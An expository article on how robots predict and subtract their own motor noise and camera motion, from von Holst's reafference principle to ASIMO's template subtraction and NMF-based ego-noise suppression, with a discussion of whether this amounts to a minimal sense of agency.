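# Cancelling self-generated noise and self-motion in robot perception, and whether it amounts to a minimal sense of agency

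## Why a moving robot has to predict its own effects on its sensors

When a humanoid robot turns its head towards a person who is speaking, the movement interferes with what it hears and sees. Noise from the neck motors, which are close to the microphones, masks part of the voice. The cameras turn with the head, so the image of a motionless room shifts sideways. Roboticists call the sound or vibration that a robot's own motors, joints, fans or footsteps add to its sensor signals *ego-noise*, and the movement of its camera or body through the world *ego-motion*. To follow the conversation, or notice that the speaker has begun to walk away, the robot has to separate what it caused from what happened in the room. A common method is to predict the self-caused part and subtract it.

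Animals face the same problem, and in 1950 physiologists proposed that they solve it the same way. Psychologists have since used this idea to explain the sense of agency, a person's sense of being the one who causes an action. This raises the question of whether a robot that cancels its own noise or motion has a *minimal sense of agency*, meaning that it registers itself in a basic way as the cause of an action or its effect, without reflection or a life story.

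Ego-noise is hard to remove partly because it comes from so near the microphones. *Augmenting Bottleneck Features of Deep Neural Network Employing Motor State* (2018) points out that a humanoid's motors and joints are closer to its microphones than the person talking to it is. In open space, sound pressure from a small source is inversely proportional to distance, so a motor ten centimetres from a microphone is 26 decibels louder there than an equally powerful source two metres away. Noise from the head is the worst case. *A hybrid framework for ego noise cancellation of a robot* reports that its methods raised the rate of correctly recognised words by up to 50% during arm and leg movements, but only up to 25% during head movements, which make "very strong" noise.

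The noise also differs between kinds of robot. According to *Open-Set Ego-Noise Separation for Legged-Robot Audition* (2026), the motors and propellers of drones produce a persistent sound with strong harmonics, while the noise of wheeled robots comes mostly from motors, fans and drivetrains. Legged robots add short broadband bangs when their feet hit the floor. The sound of each bang depends on the floor's mass, stiffness and damping, so a fixed recording of robot noise is a poor prediction of the noise a walking robot will make.

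### The additive model

The general model treats what a sensor delivers as a sum:

sensor input = self-caused part + external part

The self-caused part is *reafference*, sensory input that results from one's own movement. The external part is *exafference*, sensory input that the outside world causes. With s for the sensor input, r for the reafference, e for the exafference and t for time, the model reads

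s(t) = r(t) + e(t)

The robot measures only s. It wants e, so it needs an estimate of r. A *forward model* supplies one: it predicts sensory input from the current state and a motor command, the signal that the controller sends to an actuator. The copy of the command that goes into this prediction is the *efference copy*. If p(t) is the predicted self-caused part, subtraction leaves the *residual*:

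residual(t) = s(t) − p(t) = e(t) + [r(t) − p(t)]

The residual equals the external part of the signal only when the prediction is exact. If the model predicts too little motor noise, some of the noise stays in the signal, and the robot may classify it as an outside sound. If the model predicts too much, the subtraction also removes part of the voice.

A *comparator* is a process that compares the predicted input with the actual input and measures how well they match. Subtraction is easily confused with comparison because both start from the same two signals, but a machine can subtract the prediction and pass the residual straight to a speech recogniser without any component that measures how good the prediction was.

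Sound pressures add, so a microphone records the sum of the robot's own noise and the sounds around it. Pixel brightness does not add in this way, because a person who walks across a room hides the wall behind them. With cameras, engineers therefore usually apply the model to *optical flow*, the apparent motion of points across the image. Suppose a camera with 640 pixels across a 60-degree field of view turns right at 60 degrees per second and takes 30 images per second. It turns two degrees between images, which shifts the stationary background about 21 pixels to the left. A person walking to the right at 5 pixels per image then appears to drift 16 pixels to the left. Subtracting the 21-pixel leftward shift caused by the turn leaves the person's own motion of 5 pixels to the right. Rotation is easier to predict than other camera motion because the shift it produces does not depend on how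 far away things are. When the camera also travels forwards or sideways, near objects move across the image faster than distant ones, so the prediction requires distances as well.

Whether self-generated sensory input is a disturbance depends on the task. *A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes how an African mormyrid fish's own electric pulse is noise when the fish listens for its neighbours, but a useful signal when it probes nearby objects by the distortions they produce. *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* (Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer, 2021) goes further and treats reafference in general as a resource, because moving gives an animal information it would not otherwise get.

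### Origin of the idea

In 1950 the German researchers Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt published a paper on what they called the reafference principle. Physiologists at the time mostly studied reflexes, in which a stimulus leads to a movement. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt instead asked what happens in the central nervous system with the sensory input caused by a motor output (translated by Hoffmann, 2018, in *Anticipations in Perception and Action Control*).

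Their best-known experiment used a fly. When a striped surround turns around a resting fly, the fly turns with it, a reflex that steadies its view. When the fly turns voluntarily, its view also sweeps past, but the reflex does not pull it back. Either the reflex switches off during voluntary movement, or the nervous system subtracts the expected sweep. To find out which, the two researchers rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed the horizontal motion that its eyes delivered. Fukutomi and Carlson recount that the fly then circled without stopping once it had begun to turn in either direction. Subtraction would produce this circling, but merely switching off the reflex would not. With the head rotated, the input has the opposite sign to the prediction, so r = −p, and the residual becomes −2p instead of zero. The reflex responds to this doubled signal by turning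 the fly further the same way. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* notes that the fly moved more or less normally in darkness, as one would expect if the circling depended on vision.

Roger Sperry reached a similar conclusion in the same year. He rotated one eye of a swellfish by 180 degrees, covered the other eye, and saw the fish circle. He then removed the balance organs or parts of the brain, and the circling stopped only when he removed the part of the optic tectum, a visual centre of the midbrain, that received input from the rotated eye. Sperry named the internal signal a *corollary discharge*. Many authors now use his term and "efference copy" interchangeably, but Fukutomi and Carlson reserve "efference copy" for a signal that subtracts from sensory input. A corollary discharge can be any motor-related timing signal that affects sensory processing, including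 one that simply blocks input for a moment.

Hoffmann reports two observations on people that fit the subtraction scheme. When patients with polyneuritis, a nerve disease that weakens feedback from the muscles, press a hand against a wall, they feel the wall give way a little. The prediction exceeds the reafference, and the patient perceives the difference as movement of the wall. The physician Kornmüller paralysed participants' eye muscles with curare and asked them to look to the right. Their eyes stayed still, but they saw the surroundings jump to the right. The predicted leftward shift of the image did not occur, just as it would not have occurred if the surroundings had moved with the eyes.

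However, Hoffmann argues that a literal copy of a motor command cannot be subtracted from sensory input. A command to the eye specifies contractions of at least three pairs of muscles, while the resulting input is a pattern of signals across the retina. A forward model has to translate the command into the sensory input that usually follows it. A robot needs the same translation, because a target angle for a neck joint contains no sound spectrum or shift in pixels.

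Later theories of motor control centred on the forward model. In these theories, the motor system issues a command together with an efference copy, and the brain uses the copy to predict the sensory change, then subtracts the prediction from what arrives (summarised in Kiepe, Kraus and Hesselmann, 2021, *Sensory Attenuation in the Auditory Modality as a Window Into Predictive Processing*). This would explain *sensory attenuation*, in which people perceive sensations they cause themselves as weaker, or their brains respond less to them. In one common experiment, participants repeat the syllable "ah" while researchers record their brain activity (Whitford and Ford, 2026, *A primer on corollary discharges*). The auditory cortex responds less to the live voice than to a recording of it, and the reduction disappears when the researchers distort the voice on its way back to the ear. The prediction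 therefore seems to include what the voice should sound like, not just that a sound is due.

A rival account, *predictive processing*, holds that the brain constantly predicts all of its input. It should therefore attenuate any expected stimulus, whether or not a motor command made that stimulus predictable. Kiepe and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Some experiments show a reduced response to predictable sounds that the listener did not produce, while others suggest that producing the sound has an effect beyond that of predictability. The dispute has a practical counterpart in robotics, where an engineer can choose whether to base the robot's predictions on its motor commands.

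### Four sources of information about self-movement

A robot can learn about its own movement from its motor commands, its joint encoders, an inertial sensor, or the sensor stream that the movement disturbs.

The command is available before the movement starts, so the forward model has time to compute a prediction. But the command specifies only the intended movement, and a heavy load or an obstacle can make the actual movement quite different. Encoders measure the position and velocity of each joint, giving the robot *proprioception*. They are often better for predicting gear noise, since the noise depends on how fast the joint actually turned. But encoders measure only joint movement, so a wheel spinning in loose sand produces normal readings while the vehicle stands still. An inertial sensor measures the movement of the part it is mounted on, using a gyroscope to measure the rate of turning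 and usually an accelerometer as well.

The fourth source needs no extra sensor. *Visual odometry* estimates a camera's movement from changes between successive images. It relies on most of the scene being motionless, so that the motion most image points share comes from the camera. A similar approach works for sound. *Partially Adaptive Multichannel Joint Reduction of Ego-noise and Environmental Noise* (2023) proposes a model that learns beforehand what the robot's noise sounds like and how it reaches the microphones. The method then infers from the noisy recording when the robot's noise rises and falls, while fitting a second model to unknown noise from the surroundings.

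Motor commands and sensory feedback normally occur together in animals, so neuroscientists have had to intervene to tell their effects apart. Fukutomi and Carlson describe two ways to do this. An experimenter can move the sense organ by hand, which produces feedback without a command, or paralyse the muscles, which leaves the command without the movement. In crayfish, some visual neurons stopped responding to moving objects during eye movements, even when the experimenter moved the eye, so sensory feedback must have been enough. In restrained crickets, a neuron that responds to air currents was inhibited whenever the nerve to a leg fired in bursts, although the leg could not move, so the inhibition came from the motor system.

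Both interventions carry over to a robot's head:

| Source | Someone turns the head by hand | The controller orders a turn, but the neck is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Motor command | Reports no turn | Reports a turn that does not happen |
| Joint encoders | Report the turn | Report no turn |
| Inertial sensor in the head | Reports the turn | Reports no turn |
| Camera image | Slides | Stays still |

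Many working systems use the last three sources without any motor command. This is fine for noise reduction or navigation. A robot still needs a steady image when somebody pushes it, and a gyroscope helps no matter who caused the motion. Strictly speaking, though, such a robot does not isolate reafference. If a visitor turns the robot's head, the resulting image motion is ego-motion, but it counts as exafference because the visitor caused it. A system that relies on the gyroscope removes it anyway.

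A robot that ignores its own motor commands has no direct record of having started a movement, which matters for the question of agency. It can detect that its head turned without detecting that it caused the turn. Jékely and colleagues make the same distinction for the many marine animals that have statocysts, small organs in which a grain shifts as the body tilts. The grain shifts the same way whether the animal tilted itself or a wave tilted it, and the animal can right itself without knowing which happened. They argue that it would need some form of corollary discharge to tell the two apart. When nobody touches a robot in the laboratory, its movements nearly always match its commands, so a good noise-reduction score does not show whether it could tell its own movements from those imposed on it.

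### The minimal self and the sense of agency

The philosopher Shaun Gallagher used the term *minimal self* for self-consciousness without anything that depends on memory, language or a life story. He defined it as "consciousness of oneself as an immediate subject of experience, unextended in time". Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner (2019), in *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures*, adopt this definition for robotics, along with Gallagher's two aspects of the minimal self. The *sense of agency* is the sense of being the one who causes or generates an action. The *sense of ownership* is the sense of being the one who undergoes an experience. The two usually occur together, but involuntary movement involves ownership without agency. If someone lifts your arm, you feel it rising but don't feel that you are raising it. A robot that tracks its movements only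 through encoders or a gyroscope is at best in a similar position.

The sense of agency also differs from actual agency. People sometimes feel responsible for events they did not cause, and sometimes fail to recognise their own doing. Similarly, every robot with a noisy motor causes noise, whether or not it registers itself as the cause.

Gallagher's definition refers to consciousness, and some authors link the mechanism itself to consciousness. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* traces such proposals to the work of von Holst and Sperry. There is no accepted way to test whether a robot feels anything when it cancels its motor noise, which is a separate question from what it registers and does. Georgie and colleagues note that researchers can inspect a robot's algorithm directly, which they cannot do with a human brain, but leave open how to measure a "subjective"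 experience in a machine.

This discussion covers only the functional question, which is whether the robot has an internal state that differs depending on whether the robot or something else caused a change in its sensors, and whether its later behaviour depends on that state. According to the comparator theory of agency, this state is a match between predicted and actual input, though critics object that a match is not enough. A noise filter has no such state if it subtracts the predicted noise, passes what remains to a speech recogniser, and keeps no record of how well the prediction fitted.

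## A humanoid that recognises speech while moving: subtracting stored noise templates

Between 2009 and 2011, engineers at Honda's research institutes and the Tokyo Institute of Technology developed a noise filter to help ASIMO, Honda's walking humanoid, recognise speech while moving. The filter looks up the noise the robot made during a similar earlier movement and subtracts it from the microphone signal. Ince, Nakadai and colleagues (2009) introduced this method, *template subtraction*, in *Ego noise suppression of a robot using template subtraction*.

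The usual ways of cleaning up speech don't work well on noise from joint motors. *Spectral subtraction* splits the sound into frequency bands and subtracts an estimate of the noise from each. The estimate normally comes from the recent past, which works for the steady hum of a fan. But a neck motor speeds up, runs and brakes within about a second, so the estimate is already out of date. Microphone arrays separate sounds by direction, but ASIMO's motors sit close to the microphones and under body shells. Ince, Nakadai and colleagues, in *A Robust Speech Recognition System against the Ego Noise of a Robot* (2010), describe the resulting noise as partly directional and partly diffuse, so it fits neither the usual model of a competing speaker nor that of background noise.

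The same movement makes nearly the same noise each time, so a robot can predict the noise from what its joints are doing. *Automatic Speech Recognition Under Ego-motion Noise of a Robot*, by Ince, Nakadai and colleagues, compares repeated recordings of the same fast neck turn. The recordings varied in length by only a few samples, and their loudness curves stayed close to the average. Acceleration and braking were the most troublesome phases, while the spectrum hardly changed at constant speed.

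Nishimura, Nakano and colleagues had already used this in *Speech recognition for a robot under its motor noises* (2006). They stored a noise recording for each of a robot's gestures and compared the incoming sound with the recording for the current gesture to find the parts that motor noise had spoiled. This suits a robot with a few fixed gestures, but for free movement a program would need a separate recording for every combination of starting angle, target, speed and acceleration, and would have to find the exact moment at which each recording should start. Ince and colleagues instead cut the noise recordings into slices about a hundredth of a second long and labelled each slice with the state of the joints at that moment.

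### Recording the templates

To build the database, the robot moves while nobody speaks. Sensors report the angle of each joint every few milliseconds. A program calculates the joint's velocity from successive angles and its acceleration from successive velocities. For a robot with N joints, this gives a list of 3N numbers:

[angle₁, velocity₁, acceleration₁, …, angleN, velocityN, accelerationN]

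The program scales every number to lie between −1 and 1, so that each has the same influence on the later search.

Meanwhile, a microphone records the noise, and the program computes the spectrum of each slice, which is the strength of the sound in each frequency band. A separate method first removes the steady background noise. *Assessment of single-channel ego noise estimation methods* (Ince, Nakadai and colleagues, 2011) explains that no single estimator can track both fast-changing motor noise and steady background noise. The program then pairs each list of joint values with the spectrum from the same instant to form a template.

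The method assumes that a motor's noise depends on its position, velocity and acceleration, that similar joint states produce similar spectra, and that the noise of the whole body is the sum of the noises of its joints. The team considered a neural network, which other engineers had tried on a small robot, but expected it to train slowly on so much data and to adapt poorly during use.

### Finding the nearest template

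When the robot is in use, the program reads the joints again for each new slice of sound and searches for the template with the most similar joint values. It measures similarity by the ordinary straight-line distance between the current state q and a stored state s:

d(q, s) = √[(q₁ − s₁)² + (q₂ − s₂)² + … + (q₃N − s₃N)²]

Suppose a robot has a single joint, whose scaled angle, velocity and acceleration are now (0.2, 0.5, 0.0). A template recorded at (0.1, 0.5, 0.1) is 0.14 away, and one recorded at (0.2, 0.1, 0.0) is 0.4 away. The program uses the nearer template's spectrum as its prediction of the noise.

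Ince and colleagues compare their method with the way weakly electric fish remove the effects of their own electric signals. In their account, the fish learns what template to subtract for a particular motor plan. The 2006 gesture method was closer to this, because the motion command selected the recording. ASIMO selects a template from the measured state of its joints, so it would use the same template if a visitor moved the arm by hand.

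### Subtracting the noise without losing the speech

For example, if the microphone measured a power of 100 in a frequency band where the template had a power of 36, subtraction would leave 64. The actual noise may be stronger than the template, so the program can multiply the template by an *over-subtraction factor* before subtracting it. With a factor of 2, the same template would leave 100 − 72 = 28.

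Subtracting twice a template of 60 from a measured power of 100 would leave −20, and power cannot be negative. Setting such bands to zero leaves isolated peaks that come and go between silent bands. Listeners hear these peaks as metallic tones switching on and off, which engineers call *musical noise*. A *spectral floor* reduces the effect by always keeping at least some fraction of the measured power. With a floor of one tenth, this band keeps a power of 10.

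Both settings appear in the formula that the team used for ASIMO:

gain = max(1 − α × D/X, β)

cleaned value = gain × X

Here X is the measured value in the band, D is the template, α is the over-subtraction factor and β is the floor. The team usually set β to 0.5 on ASIMO, which kept the filter from removing more than half of the measured value in any band. In the example, the results of 28 and 10 would both become 50.

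Even a perfect template would not recover the speech exactly. Sound pressures add, but powers add only on average, because two waves of the same frequency can reinforce or cancel each other. If the speech in a band has an amplitude of 8 and the motor noise an amplitude of 6, their powers are 64 and 36, but the microphone can measure any power from 4 to 196, depending on how the two waves line up. The template contains the noise's power but not its alignment with the speech, so subtracting 36 gives the correct speech power of 64 only on average.

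For this reason the 2010 system also used a *missing-feature mask*, which gives each part of the spectrum a weight so that the recogniser can ignore unreliable parts. Engineers had used such masks on ASIMO to recognise people talking at the same time, as in *Design and Implementation of a Robot Audition System*. To find the parts that motor noise had spoiled, Ince and colleagues cleaned the sound in two ways, once with a microphone array and once with template subtraction. They then calculated how far the results disagreed in each band:

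disagreement = |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the energies that the array and the templates leave. If the array leaves 60 and the templates leave 40, the disagreement is 0.2. If they leave 90 and 10, it is 0.8. Above a threshold of 0.75, the band gets a weight of zero and has no influence on the recognised word. Below the threshold, the weight should fall as the disagreement grows. The printed formula makes it rise, which contradicts the paper's own explanation and is presumably a slip of sign.

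The disagreement increases when the template is poor, but also when the array fails, so the mask cannot be used to measure how well the robot predicted its own noise.

### Tests with recorded speech

The results below use the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the speech relative to that of the noise. At 0 decibels the two are equal, and at −5 decibels the noise has about three times the power of the speech. In the 2009 and 2010 tests, the team recorded motor noise and speech separately and mixed them by computer to set this ratio exactly. The mixtures therefore fit the additive model by construction, and the tests did not involve anyone speaking to a moving robot.

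The first tests used a robot head much like ASIMO's, with one microphone, in a room with strong echoes. The head always made the same movement, a turn of 140 degrees at up to 200 degrees per second. The program had the average of many recordings of this turn, so the tests show how well subtraction works when the noise is easy to predict. Ince and colleagues scored the sound with PESQ, a standard estimate of how listeners would rate speech quality, from −0.5 to 4.5. Subtracting the average template raised the score from 0.36 to 2.68. They then subtracted a further amount that depended on how much the noise varied between recordings. With a floor of 0.2 or less, every version of this extra subtraction scored lower than the untreated sound.

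Subtracting the average template also improved speech recognition, reducing the word error rate by 12% at 17 decibels and by 16% at 8 decibels. Stronger subtraction helped only when the noise was strong, and again made recognition worse when the speech was already much louder than the motor.

The second set of tests used ASIMO itself and the nearest-template search. The robot turned its head at random while its arms made grasping movements, moving ten joints at once. Thirty minutes of this provided the database, and another ten minutes provided the test noise. The team tested recognition of 216 Japanese words with 35 stretches of noise, using one of the eight microphones on the head. The word correct rate (the share of words recognised correctly) rose by up to 10% at noise levels that the team considered realistic for conversation. The method gave large improvements on all but two of the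 35 stretches. A template made from the test noise itself did even better, and the team attributed most of the gap to joint states for which the database had no similar template.

In 2010 the team added the masks and used all eight microphones. They tested the system on 236 Japanese words spoken by four women and four men, who were always directly in front of the robot. Head movements were on average 8.4 decibels noisier than arm movements. The word correct rate rose by an average of 15% for arm noise between 0 and 5 decibels, and by 18% for head noise between −5 and 0 decibels. The baseline was a single-microphone recogniser adapted to the robot's noise, which is harder to beat than an ordinary recogniser. Part of the gain came from adding faint white noise to cover the musical noise left by the earlier cleaning. The robot added more white noise whenever the head joints moved, and at that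 higher level the masks added little benefit.

A patent application from the same group separates the contribution of the templates from that of the microphone array. Nakadai, Gokhan and colleagues (2010), in *Acoustic Data Processor And Acoustic Data Processing Method*, report these word correct rates at −5 decibels:

| Noise reduction | Arm movement | Head movement | Head and arm movement |
|---|---|---|---|
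| None | 73% | 37% | 30% |
| Template subtraction | 80% | 69% | 69% |
| Microphone array | 96% | 53% | 50% |

The array works best on arm noise because the arms lie in a different direction from a speaker in front of the robot. Noise from the neck motors reverberates inside the head, right beside the microphones, so the array cannot separate it cleanly by direction. Template subtraction does not rely on direction, so Nakadai and colleagues use it whenever the head moves faster than a small threshold and use the array otherwise.

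The templates add 32 percentage points for head movement in this table. That is more than the best gain for head noise in *A hybrid framework for ego noise cancellation of a robot*, so the gain evidently depends on the test conditions.

The largest reported gain comes from the complete system. Ince, Nakadai and colleagues (2011), in *Whole body motion noise cancellation of a robot*, report that it raised word correct rates by up to 50 percentage points over a single microphone, across arm, leg and head movements. This gain combines the effects of the microphone array, the templates and the switching, so it does not measure how well the robot predicts its noise.

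### The same method for touch

Motor vibration interferes with touch in much the same way. The PR2, a research robot built by Willow Garage, has an accelerometer in each gripper that picks up the small vibrations of contact with an object. The gears of the wrist and gripper shake the same sensor at similar frequencies, so an ordinary frequency filter cannot separate the two. Kuchenbecker and McMahan (2012), in *Spectral Subtraction of Robot Motion Noise for Improved Event Detection*, used spectral subtraction to remove the gear noise and cited the work on ASIMO as a precedent. They also modelled their approach on the efference-copy theory of human perception, although they predicted the noise from joint velocities measured by encoders rather than from motor commands.

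They recorded the vibration at 21 velocities of each joint, from full speed in one direction to full speed in the other, giving 441 combinations. For each combination they stored the average spectrum plus one standard deviation. Adding the standard deviation subtracts more from frequency bands where the noise varies a lot, without a fixed over-subtraction factor.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of joints. To avoid recording them all, the researchers tested whether they could record each joint moving alone and add the spectra, which takes only 41 recordings for two joints. The sums were accurate up to about half of the wrist's top speed. Beyond that, the error reached 15%. At high speeds the vibration also seemed to depend on the position of the joints, which their model did not include.

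In a test of the filter, a small electric tapper fixed to the robot's forearm produced taps while the wrist and gripper moved at random speeds. The filter reduced the average noise from 0.27 to 0.02 metres per second squared. It also reduced the peak of the taps by 63%, from 3.41 to 1.27, but the signal-to-noise ratio still rose from 22 to 36 decibels.

A second test used taps recorded while the robot stood still, so the correct output was known, and added recorded motor vibration about as strong as the taps. Subtraction improved the signal-to-noise ratio by about 20 decibels between taps but left it about the same during them. Quieter pauses are still useful when a person controls the robot from a distance and feels its vibrations through a handle. Kuchenbecker and McMahan had noticed that users turn the feedback down until they hardly feel the robot's own movement, so a quieter background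 would let them turn it up.

Fast movements still produced spikes of noise that an operator or a simple detector could mistake for contact.

### Where stored noise no longer fits

Thirty minutes of recording covers very little of what a humanoid can do. At one slice every 12.5 milliseconds, it yields 144,000 templates, whereas ten joints with only five positions and five speeds each would have about 95 trillion possible states. Ince and colleagues expected a new random movement to have no close match in the database, so they tested ASIMO on paths similar to those in the training session, with slightly shifted end points. Their results show how well the method handles variations on familiar movements but provide little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

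When no good template exists, the search still returns the nearest one. It calculates a distance every time, and a large distance could serve as a warning, but the 2009 system subtracted the template regardless. It therefore could not detect when the robot was making an unfamiliar noise.

A changed load causes a different kind of error. If ASIMO lifts a full bottle along the same path and at the same speed as it would move an empty hand, its joint angles, velocities and accelerations are the same. The search therefore returns the template for the empty hand, even though the motors work harder and probably sound different. Measurements of motor current or torque could distinguish the two cases, but the templates contain neither.

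Wear has a similar effect, because the gears gradually stop sounding like the recordings. The team said heat and changes in the material might cause such drift, and suggested updating the database while the robot works. *Incremental learning for ego noise estimation of a robot* (Ince, Nakadai and colleagues, 2011) describes a version that adds new templates and revises old ones during use. It also reduced the size of the database, and gave better sound quality and recognition than conventional single-microphone methods of estimating noise. However, a template recorded while somebody is talking will contain the voice, and the filter will later subtract it.

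Movement can also change noise that does not come from the joints. When the head turns, the microphones move relative to the robot's cooling fan, so the fan noise reaches them from a different direction. Ince, Nakamura and colleagues (2011), in *Assessment of general applicability of ego noise estimation*, extended the templates to cover this noise and reported better speech recognition and sound localisation during head and arm movements.

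Some loss of speech is unavoidable when voice and motor share a frequency band. In the tests with the single neck movement, strong subtraction removed 76% of the energy at the onsets of motor noise, the moments when the noise rises sharply, but also about 15% of the energy at the onsets of speech. Robots use onsets to locate a sound because echoes have not yet arrived. The team therefore recommended strong subtraction for locating a speaker, where false onsets from the motors do the most harm, and mild subtraction for recognising words.

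These early results date from 2009 to 2012. In *Robot ego‐noise suppression with labanotation‐template subtraction*, Jaroslavceva, Wake and colleagues later found that methods using short templates or neural networks performed poorly in some practical cases, including noise that lasts through a long movement. They still subtracted templates, but described the movements with Labanotation, a system for writing down dance. Other engineers used learned models of the noise, as in *Partially adaptive Multichannel joint reduction of ego-noise*.

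## From small humanoids to walking robots: learned noise models with and without motor data

Each of ASIMO's templates holds the complete noise spectrum at one moment, so a robot with many joints would need an enormous number of them. Later methods learn a small set of spectra that recur in the noise and add them in varying amounts. If a neck motor and an elbow motor run at once, the program can add a neck spectrum to an elbow spectrum, even if nobody recorded the two motors together.

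The program still has to estimate how strong each spectrum is at any moment. Joint sensors can help, but the program can also fit the spectra to the microphone signal alone. Several teams have run the same filter with and without motor data, which is a more direct test of what the motor data contribute than the tests on ASIMO were.

### Adding up a few typical spectra

The most common technique is *non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF). It starts from a spectrogram, a table V with a row for each frequency band and a column for each short slice of time. Every number in the table gives the strength of the sound in one band at one moment. NMF approximates this table by multiplying two smaller ones:

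V ≈ W × H

Each column of W is a typical spectrum. The matching row of H is its *activation*, which gives the strength of that spectrum at each moment. Engineers call W a dictionary and its columns entries. With K entries, the approximation for band f at time t is

V(f, t) ≈ W(f, 1) × H(1, t) + W(f, 2) × H(2, t) + … + W(f, K) × H(K, t)

None of these numbers may be negative, so one entry can never cancel another.

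Take a dictionary with three frequency bands (low, middle and high) and two entries. The neck motor has the spectrum (4, 2, 0) and the arm motor has (0, 1, 3). If the neck's activation is 2 and the arm's is 1, the predicted noise is

2 × (4, 2, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (8, 5, 3)

To learn the dictionary, engineers record the robot moving while nobody speaks. The program fills W and H with arbitrary positive numbers and adjusts them in turn until their product is close to the recorded spectrogram. It then keeps W and discards H, because the same spectra will recur at different times.

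When the robot is in use, the program holds the noise entries fixed and estimates new activations for them. It also needs a model of the speech, often a second set of entries that it fits to the incoming sound. This gives estimates of the noise and the speech in each band. Many systems then use a *Wiener filter*, which keeps a share of the measured sound equal to the speech's share of the estimated total. If the estimates for a band are 6 for speech and 2 for noise, the filter keeps 6/8, or 75%.

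### Using motor data to set the activations

Fitting the noise entries to a mixture of noise and speech can remove the speech along with the noise. Suppose the robot turns its neck while its arm hangs still, and somebody speaks. The neck motor contributes (8, 4, 0) and the voice happens to contribute (0, 2, 6), so the microphone measures (8, 6, 6). Two parts neck and two parts arm also add up to (8, 6, 6). A program that has only the sound may therefore attribute the voice to the arm motor and remove it.

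The joint encoders show that the arm is still. If the program uses this to set the arm's activation to zero, its noise estimate becomes (8, 4, 0) and the remainder is (0, 2, 6), which is the voice.

*Ego-Noise Reduction Using a Motor Data-Guided Multichannel Dictionary* (2016) describes a selection of this kind for a robot with several microphones. Its dictionary entries describe both the noise's spectrum and how the noise reaches the different microphones. Classifiers use the motors' current state to pick the entries likely to matter, so the program has fewer to search. This cut the computation by a third in typical cases, with noise reduction at least as good as before. The gain was larger when the head moved and carried the microphones with it. For this case, the engineers trained dictionaries for different microphone positions, and the version with motor data performed significantly better.

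A firm selection has the drawback that the filter cannot use an entry that the classifier has wrongly ruled out. Schmidt, Brendel and colleagues (2020), in *Motor data-regularized nonnegative matrix factorization for ego-noise suppression*, used a looser constraint. They leave all the entries available but penalise the program for giving them different activations at moments when the joints were in a similar state. In its usual form, a penalty like this changes the quantity that the program minimises to

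mismatch between V and W × H + λ × sum over all pairs of moments i, j of S(i, j) × ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²

Here S(i, j) is the similarity of the joint states at moments i and j, h(i) is the list of activations at moment i, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In one of the team's examples, two moments with closely matching joint states had a similarity of about 0.9.

Suppose the neck made the same turn a few seconds earlier, when nobody was speaking, and the activations were (2, 0). The false solution with a moving arm has activations of (2, 2). With a similarity of 0.9 and λ = 1, its penalty is 0.9 × [(2 − 2)² + (0 − 2)²] = 3.6. The program can avoid this penalty by attributing the extra sound to the speech entries. If the arm does sound different this time, perhaps because it is carrying something, a large enough mismatch with the recording can still outweigh the penalty.

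The error in this example occurs in practice. In spectrograms published by Schmidt and colleagues, the noise estimate from sound alone partly followed the speech. Most of these false components faded or disappeared once motor data constrained the fit. Across a large variety of movements, the method suppressed noise better with motor data than without. *Multichannel nonnegative matrix factorization with motor data-regularized activations for robust ego-noise suppression* (Schmidt and Kellermann, 2021) then applied the same constraint to recordings from several microphones.

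### Methods that use only the microphones

Kazuhiro Nakadai, who had worked on ASIMO's templates, later developed a method that uses no joint data. In *Ego-Noise Suppression for Robots Based on Semi-Blind Infinite Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2017), Nakadai, Tezuka and Yoshida argue that predicting noise from joint positions, velocities and accelerations is unreliable because motion and noise "are not always correlated".

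Their method is *semi-blind* because the program has the noise entries in advance but must find the speech entries in the incoming sound. The word "infinite" refers to how it chooses the size of the dictionary. An engineer cannot tell beforehand how many spectra a robot's noise contains, since a joint may produce more than one, so the program starts with many candidate entries, gives each a gain, and pushes the gains of unnecessary entries towards zero.

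In *Semi-Blind Infinite Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Ego-motion Noise Suppression*, Tezuka, Yoshida and Nakadai report detailed tests of an earlier version. They compared it with template subtraction on Hearbo, a humanoid that moved up to five joints of its right arm. They used one microphone on its forehead and a loudspeaker 1.2 metres in front of it.

The first comparison used the same noise recording for training and testing. Seven noise entries gave a signal-to-noise ratio of 7.2 decibels, about the same as 1,022 templates gave. With 8,431 templates the ratio rose to 14.6 decibels, but that database held one template for every 12 milliseconds of the training noise, so it was nearly a copy of the test noise.

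The second comparison used new recordings of speech from the loudspeaker while the arm moved:

| Joints moving | Dictionary, sound only (dB) | Best result with templates (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3.5 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 2.4 |

The dictionary came from recordings of one joint moving at a time, yet it beat the templates even when several joints moved together. The comparison favoured the templates, because the team used whichever number of templates scored best on each test. The small databases did better here, whereas the largest had done best before. Tezuka and colleagues attribute this to the noise varying each time the robot repeats a movement, so a detailed record of one repetition fits the next one badly.

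The comparison has two weaknesses. The team used its own score and had to calculate it slightly differently for the templates, which do not produce a separate estimate of the speech. More importantly, the two methods differ in much more than their use of joint data. The dictionary adds spectra together and adjusts their strength to match the current sound, while template subtraction uses a stored spectrum as it is. The results show that the newer method is better, but a dictionary that also used joint data might have done better still, as one did for Schmidt and colleagues, because even an imperfect correlation between motion and noise can be informative.

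The team also had a practical reason to avoid joint data. Their second robot, the small commercial humanoid Robovie-W, carries out commands but cannot report its joint angles, so the ASIMO method was impossible on it. A forward model could still have used the commands, but the team relied on the microphone alone and obtained a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.9 decibels.

Hearbo's training recordings included background noise from the room, so the program learned dictionary entries for it and later removed it along with the arm noise. This was convenient for speech recognition, but it shows that the filter removes whatever resembles its training recordings, whether or not the robot caused the sound.

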